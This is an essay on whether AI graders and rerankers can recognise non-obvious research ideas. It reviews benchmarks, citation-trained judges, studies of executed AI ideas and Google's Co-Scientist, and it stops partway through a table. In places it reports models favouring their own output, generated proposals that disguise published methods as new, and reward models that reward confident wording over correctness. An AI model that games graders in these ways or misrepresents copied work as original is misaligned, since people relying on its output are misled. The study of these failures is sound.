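The press release said that papers that failed to replicate were cited "153 times more", which confuses a difference with a multiple, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) pointed out in a blog post. Gelman also agreed with Carol Ting, who had written to him about the paper, that it is a mistake to sort papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" by whether a single repeat reached statistical significance. One commenter suggested that careless reviewing needn't be the cause, because strange results are both more likely to be flukes and more likely to attract attention. If so, a grader that rewards surprise or citations will favour some flukes even when reviewers are careful.

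Other evidence is mixed. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy acknowledge that the gap is small and not statistically significant among the psychology papers alone. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that citations don't predict whether a study will replicate. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found the reverse of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result in systems biology, where models whose results other researchers could reproduce had about 3.4 more citations each from 2013 to 2020.

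Failed replications do seem to reduce a paper's citations eventually. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) followed 228 psychology papers and estimated a 14% reduction, from about 24 citations a year to 21. The decline grew with time, though other changes in the field may have contributed to it. The papers still received most of their expected citations, so a grader trained on citation counts would still be trained to treat them as successes.

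Replication failures are also common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 published claims and confirmed 151, or 55.1%. Most of Scientific Judge's training pairs come from physics, where the relationship between citations and truth may differ. But a grader can't check correctness if its training signal is unrelated to correctness in some fields and possibly opposed to it in others.

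### Fashionable or non-obvious

Tong and colleagues print some of the judge's reasoning, and much of it concerns visibility. The judge predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would get more citations than a tool for extracting information from documents, and gave the report's "brand power" as a reason. It also picked a report on a new language model over a formally verified method, partly on the grounds that the language model was in a "trending" area. Both predictions were correct. The models that graded the Thinker gave similar reasons. Gemini 3 Pro called one of the Thinker's ideas "better-branded" and praised another for its "trending, scalable methodologies". A model's stated reasons may not have determined its choice, but these are sensible reasons for predicting citations.

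Papers also get cited for usefulness that has little to do with insight. In another pair, the judge correctly chose a software library for 3D data over a new method for adding detail to 3D scans. Many researchers need such a library and cite it whether or not it surprised them.

A paper can be both popular and non-obvious, and the judge's gains on pairs with matched topics suggest that it learned more than which subjects were in fashion. Tong and colleagues did not test whether it favours non-obvious ideas. Researchers could do so by asking experts to rate ideas for obviousness, then checking which ones the judge prefers when their quality is similar.

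Counting citations early probably biases the judge against some non-obvious ideas. The test on 2025 papers used citation counts from July 2026, when the oldest papers had been out for about a year and a half. An idea that other researchers can use at once will gather citations in that time, while one they need years to understand or accept will look like a failure. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers start slowly, and suggest modelling how citations accumulate. Even then, the judge would have to recognise slow starters among new ideas from their abstracts alone.

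## Can models recognise a non-obvious idea? Two comparisons with experts

Citations take years to build up, but an expert can judge an idea as soon as someone proposes it. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare experts' judgments of new ideas with those of language models. In the first, model graders tended to rate research questions by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as less obvious than questions from published papers, while experts leaned towards the opposite judgment. In the second, nearly every model did no better than chance at picking which AI safety research proposal a researcher had preferred. The experts also disagreed with each other a great deal, so there may often be no agreed answer.

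### Questions from published papers

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) introduces RQ-Bench, a benchmark of research questions. A question is easier to judge than a full research idea because the grader doesn't have to work out whether a method would succeed.

The questions came from computer science papers from January 2025 to April 2026 that were in the most cited tenth of their subfield and had appeared in a journal or at a conference. For each paper, language models identified the earlier papers that had influenced it most, listed the gaps in that work that the paper addressed, and wrote out the questions it had tried to answer. This produced 1,434 questions from 746 papers. People checked 50 of the questions and agreed in every case that the paper addressed the question.

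Six models then read the same earlier papers and wrote five questions of their own. Two graders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro, scored all the questions for originality, for whether they addressed a gap, and for non-obviousness. The non-obviousness scale runs from 0 to 3:

- **0:** a trivial follow-up that any reader would suggest
- **1:** a somewhat obvious extension
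- **2:** a question that takes thought to come up with
- **3:** a striking angle that the earlier papers don't hint at

The graders either saw one question at a time or saw the authors' question and a model's five questions together. In both cases, Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the authors' question with the highest-scoring of the model's five. The table gives the non-obviousness results for GPT-5.5, which did better than the other five models. In the last two rows, GPT-5.5 wins only if both graders scored its question higher, and loses if either scored it lower.

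| Grader | Questions shown | GPT-5.5 wins | Tie | Authors win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One at a time | 44.5% | 48.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Side by side | 79.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One at a time | 43.3% | 49.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Side by side | 53.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Both | One at a time | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% |
| Both | Side by side | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% |

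Showing the questions side by side turned ties into wins for GPT-5.5 and hardly changed how often it lost. Breaking ties is normally a reason to compare answers directly, but it helps only if the grader picks the better answer.

GPT-5.5 also had an advantage because it got five attempts and the authors got one. If a grader ranked six equally good questions at random, one of GPT-5.5's five would come first 83% of the time. The win rates therefore don't show that its questions were less obvious.

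### What the experts preferred

Sinhahajari and colleagues tested this on 50 cases from machine learning and computational linguistics. Two experts compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's highest-scoring one, without knowing which was which. They judged only non-obviousness, on the same scale the models used.

| Who compared them | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
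|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

In one case, the earlier paper was about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The authors' question was how to use AlphaZero's kind of search to train language models to reason. GPT-5.5's question was what changes AlphaZero would need to play shogi under the entering-king rule, which covers games where a king has advanced so far that it is hard to checkmate. Both experts found the authors' question less obvious, but both models chose GPT-5.5's.

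Expert 1 preferred the authors' question by 39 cases to 7, but Expert 2 preferred it by 28 to 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The next table shows how often each pair of judges gave the same verdict. The last column shows how often we would expect them to agree if each had kept the same overall preferences but applied them to the 50 cases at random.

| Pair | Same verdict | Expected by chance |
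|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 60% | 49% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% |

The models and the experts tended toward opposite verdicts, which accounts for almost all of their disagreement. Apart from this overall difference, a model's verdict on a particular case barely helped predict an expert's. Even the two experts agreed only 11 percentage points more often than chance.

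A general bias towards GPT-5.5's style wouldn't affect a reranker's choice if GPT-5.5 had written all the candidates, because it would raise every score. The grader would only need to tell the better candidates from the worse ones. The experts saw the highest-scoring question, which a best-of-five reranker would have returned. They found it more obvious than the authors' question, but they didn't see the other four, so it may still have been the best of the five.

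### Narrow questions that sound like research gaps

The experts said many generated questions had the form of a research gap but were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues first tried to detect this by measuring how similar each question was in meaning to those papers. That failed because the authors' questions were more similar to the papers than the generated ones were.

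They then asked the two graders directly how much each question depended on an earlier paper's own method, data or results, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (the question directly studies or modifies them). Even the least dependent of GPT-5.5's five questions averaged 1.17, compared with 0.47 for the authors' questions. So the graders could recognise narrow questions when asked about narrowness, but they didn't give those questions lower scores for non-obviousness.

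The paper argues that narrowness largely explains the experts' choices. In the 50 cases, Expert 1 chose the question that a model called less dependent 72% to 76% of the time, but Expert 2 chose it only 46% to 50% of the time. Always picking the authors' question would have matched both experts more often, at 78% for Expert 1 and 56% for Expert 2. The narrowness scores therefore don't help predict the experts' choices once we know who wrote each question.

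A second experiment also counts against narrowness as the main explanation. After Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictions from the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions that were as broad as the authors' by its own scoring, but the experts still preferred the authors' questions in 62% and 56% of 50 new cases. The average non-obviousness score Gemini gave its own best questions fell from 1.81 to 1.46. Gemini may have been treating technical detail as a sign of non-obviousness.

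The contest was also uneven. The original prompt told models not to introduce themes from outside the papers they had read, so GPT-5.5 wasn't supposed to connect AlphaZero with language models. GPT-5.5 also had only the problem to work from. The authors' questions came from well-cited papers, and a model that could see the finished work had written them, so some include the solution. One asks how a reward model that adds a deliberate bias could improve a method for speeding up text generation, which was the paper's own proposal.

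These differences help explain why the authors' questions were better, but not why the grading models failed to recognise that they were. The grading instructions may be partly responsible. They required a score of zero for any question that was off-topic for the earlier papers, which could have penalised authors who took an idea into a new field. The authors' non-obviousness scores varied about three times as much as GPT-5.5's, as they would if some were zeros.

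### Ranking AI safety proposals

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had a model write every proposal for experiments in AI safety (research on preventing harm from AI systems). This avoided the contrast between human and machine writing, and it is closer to a reranker's task.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short proposals for each of 45 questions, such as why defences that pass a test fail against new attacks. Language models, with some human feedback, then narrowed these to three per question over several rounds. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the remaining proposals from 1 to 5 for overall quality, with four researchers per question. Non-obviousness was only one of the things they could consider.

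The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Models had to predict which proposal the researcher had rated higher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would get 77% right.

The 19 models scored between 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 60% (Claude Fable 5). Someone guessing on all 92 pairs would average 50% and score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the chance that at least one did as well as Fable 5 would have been about even.

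There is some evidence that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more computation for reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both settings. But small changes to the test could change the models' ranking. When the prompt asked for a model's own opinion instead of a prediction, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also reached 62%. Adding examples of the researchers' past ratings raised Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 to 41%. Judging by their explanations, the models often used the examples to learn which techniques a particular researcher liked.

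These scores are much lower than Scientific Judge's 83% at predicting citations, but that test used finished papers with very different citation counts. Here, models had already filtered the proposals. If the filter removed those that models rate as weak, the remaining differences would be the hardest for models to detect.

### How far the researchers agreed

The researchers first rated the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other two people who had rated the same proposals. Those two had discussed their ratings as a separate pair, so any agreement wasn't the result of one person persuading another.

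| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, which was 53% before and 49% after, both close to chance. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after talking to a partner, based on about 60 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so pooling opinions without discussion did not have the same effect.

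Agreement rose further when the scores had to differ by at least two points. It reached 83% for proposals answering the same question, though on only 18 comparisons, and rose from 64% to 79% for proposals answering different questions. The benchmark's pairs all have this gap, which is why the estimate of expert accuracy is as high as 77%.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the proposals were equally good. Suppose one of them really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability:

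q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to a q of 80%, and agreement of 53% to a q of 62%. So researchers could each have some ability to spot the better proposal and still agree barely more often than chance. If so, a majority vote among many of them would be a much better target than one person's opinion. However, 53% is close enough to 50% that neither proposal in a typical pair may have been better.

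The recorded discussions suggest that some disagreements would persist however many people took part. Fable 5 sorted 129 of them by cause. In 23%, someone had misread the proposal or both people found it confusing, which a discussion can fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. For example, one researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, another disliked it because it was an obvious one, and both kept their rankings after discussing it.

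An earlier trial shows how unpredictable such judgments can be. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had a model generate 40 proposals and chose the two they liked best, which was in effect best-of-40 with experts as the reranker. One proposal would have tested whether instructions such as "break the question into steps" or "check your work" make a model's written reasoning a more faithful account of how it reached its answer. They entered both in a real selection meeting, where other experts ranked them alongside proposals by professional researchers. Nobody noticed that a model had written these two. The proposal about written reasoning came last, and the other came 37th out of 74.

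The benchmark has a fairly stable target, but only because it leaves out most pairs. It also depends heavily on one researcher, who supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and on four proposals that appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without those proposals, expert accuracy falls to about 70% and Fable 5's is 62%, so the gap between them shrinks from 17 points to 8.

### The order of the proposals and the pull of the question

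Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' estimates of which was better by an average of up to 25 percentage points. Part of this was random variation, since repeating the question in the same order also changed the answers. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the models most affected by order still tended to be less accurate. A reranker that compares candidates in only one order would be subject to the full effect.

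The question itself was a larger distraction. The instructions said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that graders should judge the content instead. Yet when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each one answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed.

Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on pairs of answers to the same question. Fable 5 went from 31% to 47%, while other researchers agreed with the preferred answer on 82% of these pairs. The test had only 18 such pairs, so the numbers are rough. But models did worst on these pairs, and they are the part of the test most like reranking, which always compares answers to the same question.

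In ordinary use, a developer couldn't simply hide the question, because an insightful answer about keeping cheese fresh doesn't help someone asking about bread. The developer could first check relevance with the question visible, then hide the question while grading the candidates that pass. Nobody has tested this on the proposals.

### Asking about novelty directly

Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more practical and which was newer. They then measured how these answers correlated with the models' predictions and with the researchers' preferences.

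| Quality the model assessed | Correlation with its own prediction | Correlation with the researchers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Practicality | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models based their predictions largely on importance, which was a weak predictor of what the researchers wanted. Their novelty judgments were more informative, but the models hardly used them. A reranker might therefore work better if it prompts a model for a novelty score instead of the best idea.

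This seems to conflict with the research-question experiment, where models also judged a kind of novelty directly and did badly. But the graders in that experiment had to compare a model's question with one from a published paper, so differences between human and machine writing could have misled them. That couldn't happen here because one model had written everything. The novelty scores may also reflect something else the researchers liked. They would need to be tested on new proposals before anyone relied on them.

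### Scores that cluster in the middle

A model's written assessment may identify what is new about an idea even when its score does not reflect this. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six commercial models on 1,381 machine-learning ideas that experts had rated for novelty from 1 to 5. The models' written assessments covered most of the points the experts made. But the models' scores were nearly always 3 or 4, and five of the six models never correctly identified an idea rated 1 or 5.

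This is a serious problem for a reranker, which is meant to pick out the most novel candidates and can't do so if they get the same score as ordinary ones.

The remedy in *Think-Probe-Respond* bypasses the model's own score. It works in three steps:

1. The model reasons about the idea's novelty in words, without giving a number.
2. A small statistical classifier reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed internally at the end of its reasoning, and predicts the experts' rating. Schopf and colleagues train this classifier on ideas that experts have already rated.
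3. The program inserts a description of the predicted rating, and the model writes its explanation to match.

Across nine open models, the method's macro-F1 score was on average 22.3% higher than that of the best alternative for each model, where the alternatives included fine-tuning. Macro-F1 combines how many of the ideas with a given rating a grader finds and how often it is right when it gives that rating, then averages the results over all five ratings. But the improved graders scored only 20 to 25 out of 100, which is not much better than guessing, since choosing ratings at random would score at most about 20.

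Schopf and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that models estimate novelty fairly accurately while reasoning but then give a safe score. Their measurements offer limited support for this. The classifier averaged about 20.0 when it read the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning, compared with 22.3 at the last token, so most of the information it could use was available before the model had reasoned about the idea. The method also needs access to a model's hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers.

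### Finding what matters in real work

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, score models against facts that a program can check instead of relying on expert taste. Their benchmark, DDR-Bench, gives a model a database and no question, and leaves it to decide what is worth investigating. In one database, of hospital records, the model sees the tables of measurements and treatments but not the doctors' notes, from which Liu and colleagues extracted a checklist of facts. A grader counts how many of those facts the model's findings support. Across three databases and 2,058 facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, averaging 47.7%, and no other model passed 40%.

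This makes it harder to score well with an impressive but made-up finding, because the findings have to agree with the hidden notes. But the accuracy score gives an obvious fact as much credit as a surprising one, and gives no credit for a true discovery that the doctors missed. It measures truth and, in part, informativeness, so a reranker for insight would still need a separate score for non-obviousness.

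The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees. In research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

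A model's preference for its own work would matter little if one model wrote all the candidates, but it would distort a comparison between human and machine ideas. Trouble picking out key findings would affect any reranker for insight, which depends on that skill.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) also gives a reason to be careful with ideas that nobody else has had. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by language models with the papers that researchers in four areas of computing went on to publish. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the models' proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that researchers had passed over those ideas because they were weak. Expected success is a forecast, though, and checking it means carrying out the ideas.

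## What happened when highly rated ideas were carried out

Carrying out a research idea can take months, so most studies of idea graders stop at ratings. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University paid researchers to carry out 43 ideas. Experts' ratings of the ideas were poor predictors of their ratings of the finished projects. Google has also tested suggestions from its AI co-scientist, a program that generates and ranks scientific hypotheses. Several worked in the laboratory, but people had chosen which ones to test, so it is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed.

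### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All were ideas for new ways of prompting language models, for example to make them more factual or less biased. For each topic, a program using Claude generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates, and expanded the remaining 200 or so into full proposals. Claude then compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds. Each round matched proposals with similar running scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, and the winner of each pair gained a point.

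A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and the reviewers didn't know who had written which. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the top-ranked AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers may not have offered their best work. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

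Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Si also picked 49 ideas from the model's proposals by hand. Only 17 of them were also among the reranker's choices, and reviewers scored Si's picks higher on every measure, including overall score (5.34 to 4.85).

### Forty-three finished projects

For the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours on it. They could change details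 such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from, and each project got four or five reviews.

| Measure (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
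| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the projects began and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. It is less certain that the AI ideas ended up worse. Three of the four final differences are statistically significant if all 181 reviews count as independent, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews into one score per project, none of the final differences was significant.

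Careless work doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave the two groups' code the same average score and found the projects about equally faithful to the original proposals. People did spend less time on the AI ideas, though, averaging 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group.

Chance probably explains part of the 1.83-point difference in effectiveness. The 24 AI ideas had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, above the average of about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, below the 5.10 for all human ideas. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move back towards the average when new reviewers rate the same thing, so the AI ideas' ratings were likely to fall and the human ideas' ratings to rise. But even a full return to the earlier averages in both groups would account for at most about 0.8 points of the difference.

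Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the proposed methods would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded but might not produce a paper if they failed. Once there were results, reviewers could see, for example, that an AI-generated idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

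Some AI proposals included impractical plans. Six called for human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. For one of these six, the plan to work with native speakers of several languages had been a major reason for the high excitement scores. Leaving out all six proposals didn't change the main findings. Another proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist.

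### Did the best-rated ideas make the best projects?

A reranker has to tell good ideas from bad ones, whoever wrote them. Si and colleagues calculated how well the scores before each project correlated with the scores afterwards:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

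All of these are consistent with zero, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate relationship. For the AI ideas' overall scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.32. Disagreement among reviewers would also make any real relationship look weaker. The AI ideas had already ranked near the top, so the worst ones may have been missing.

Human experts graded the ideas, so the result doesn't depend on how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could judge them. But the model wrote the AI ideas, and newer models may propose ideas that work more often.

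### Ideas that were new only to the reviewers

Carrying out an idea shows whether it works, but not whether somebody has already published it. Reviewers in the 2024 study looked for earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers, but nobody had told them to suspect copying. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to suspect it.

The experts examined 50 research documents written by language models. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 with Si and colleagues' program. The rest were four examples that Si's team published and ten papers from another system, The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (a completely original method) to 5 (a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step). They gave 18 documents (36%) a score of 4 or 5. The earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all 50 documents),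 and Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors in the others.

Two of the four examples from Si's team were among the confirmed cases. One, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposes a way to estimate a model's confidence in its answer. It closely follows a 2023 paper but renames the parts, so that a "weighted adjacency matrix" becomes a "resonance graph".

Telling the experts to expect copying may have made them too ready to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the score by at least two points, and the final figures reflect their corrections. Human researchers also borrow and reinvent methods, and the study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that models do this more often.

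Si and colleagues' program checked for copying by searching a database of papers and having the model compare each proposal with the ten most similar papers. This removed only about 1% of the proposals. To test such checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 known papers as new proposals. With a database search, GPT-4o caught 68.5% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51.3%. Both caught about 89% when the researchers supplied the original paper, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right paper.

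A published method can still help someone who hasn't heard of it, and it may be more likely to work because somebody has already tried it. But a reranker meant to find ideas that are new to a whole field fails if it returns a published method.

### How Google's AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses

Google introduced its AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, in 2025. It runs on the company's Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research goal, and models in different roles repeat a cycle:

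1. **Generate:** they propose hypotheses based on published research.
2. **Criticise:** they review the hypotheses and debate their strengths and weaknesses.
3. **Rank:** the hypotheses compete in pairs, and the results determine their ratings.
4. **Evolve:** the models revise and combine the leading hypotheses, and the new versions join the tournament.

The ratings use the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected chance of winning is:

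E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's rating becomes:

new R_A = R_A + K × (result − E_A)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one comparison can move a rating. Suppose K is 32, A is rated 1200 and B is rated 1300. A's expected chance of winning is 36%. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.36), or about 20 points, and B loses the same number, which leaves them at about 1220 and 1280. If B wins, it gains about 12 points and A loses the same number.

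As in Scientific Judge's tournaments, a high rating means only that a hypothesis beat its competitors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, adds that in such tournaments one model usually grades another's output.

Google checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is some evidence that the tournament tends to rate true answers higher. But these questions have known answers, so a correct answer needn't be a new idea.

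### What worked in the laboratory

Google and its partners tested Co-Scientist in three areas of biomedicine. In one, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of the drugs inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory at concentrations that doctors could use in patients.

Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. He tested drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that two of the three drugs Co-Scientist selected blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate, while neither of the two drugs Peltz chose himself had any benefit. The most promising drug was vorinostat, a cancer treatment, which blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

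According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the unsuccessful drugs targeted pathways with more support in the scientific literature, so the experiment is unusually close to a comparison between obvious and non-obvious answers. But with only five drugs, it is weak evidence. If two of the five work, a random split into groups of three and two would put both in the larger group 30% of the time. Success in organoids is also an early step, and PsyPost reports that Peltz's team is still studying whether vorinostat can reduce existing fibrosis.

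### Was the answer already in the literature?

José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. For the remaining test, they deliberately gave the system that same question, as Penadés explains in the college's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The system's top hypothesis matched theirs.

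The novelty of that hypothesis is disputed. The team had already reported in a 2023 paper, which the system had received, that these pieces of DNA spread by taking the tails of viruses that infect bacteria. At that time, the researchers thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses in the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The New Scientist article *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* suggests that the system may have found the answer because it missed the supposed limitation that had held the researchers back. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits." But he also said that the other AI systems the team tried hadn't found the answer, and that some couldn't even when given the paper that described it.

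Gwern's daydreaming loop is supposed to connect published facts, so the hypothesis could still count as insightful. But the 2023 paper made it much easier to reach, and the step from what the system was given to the hypothesis was much smaller than the team's years of experiments would suggest.

The system also offered four other hypotheses. A random ordering of the five would have put the correct one first 20% of the time, so this one success is weak evidence that the ranking works. A participant in *sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, pointed out that the dispute concerns only the top hypothesis. Penadés said that the others also made sense and that the team was now working on one it had never considered. That hypothesis is a better test of insight, because nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

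### Further tests in 2026

*Nature* published the Co-Scientist research in May 2026, and Google DeepMind opened the system to individual researchers at the same time. The journal also published a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Robin's suggested treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials (Nature Asia, 2026).

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall et al., August 2026) reports tests in materials science, biology and computer science. In one test, the researchers had Co-Scientist, connected to a partly automated reactor, design a safe way to make MXenes, a family of extremely thin materials. The experiment produced a layered material with important structural similarities to MXenes. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes Co-Scientist as a rare idea generator with laboratory support for some of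 its hypotheses.

Such tests can show that a particular suggestion works, but not that the ranking helped to find it. The published successes would look the same even if Co-Scientist's low-ranked suggestions would have worked just as often. The scientists who chose what to test may also have recognised the promising suggestions themselves. And because researchers seldom publish failures, the success rate in published reports is probably higher than among all the suggestions people have tried.

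### Testing both ends of the ranking

To test a reranker directly, researchers would have to carry out both its high-ranked and low-ranked ideas without telling the people doing the work or judging the results how the ideas were ranked. If 30% of high-ranked ideas and 10% of low-ranked ideas succeed, researchers would need to try about 60 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 103 hours each, the 120 projects would take more than 12,000 hours. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing, they would cost about $320,000 before computing or laboratory expenses.

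Machine learning is a promising field for this test because AI agents can run many of the experiments. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) uses a similar design. It includes measured results for 288 ideas, and five leading models predict each score from the idea alone or with extra context. Because every idea has a result, researchers can compare the ideas a model would have picked with those it would have rejected. The design also tests whether models favour their own ideas.

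Results like these could also train a grader. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to predict which of two ideas will perform better, and notes that little research exists on graders that reward measured performance instead of plausibility. Such a grader would avoid Scientific Judge's reliance on citations. But performance alone doesn't show whether an idea was non-obvious, so a grader that always chose small, safe improvements might still do well.

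## How graders come to reward confidence and novelty over correctness

Most graders have no measured results to check an answer against, so they judge it from its text alone, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. If a grader gives extra credit for confident wording, best-of-n will tend to return confident answers, and drawing more candidates will strengthen that tendency. The same applies to novelty, or to anything else that raises a score without making an answer truer. There is good experimental evidence of this for confidence, while the case for novelty relies more on the mathematics of picking the highest-scoring answer.

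### Reward models mark down hedged answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models treat uncertainty. They took right and wrong answers to mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions, and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some. They argue that a good grader should rank plain correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers last.

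All five models broke this order. Hedging the correct answer made them choose it over a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table averages the results over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
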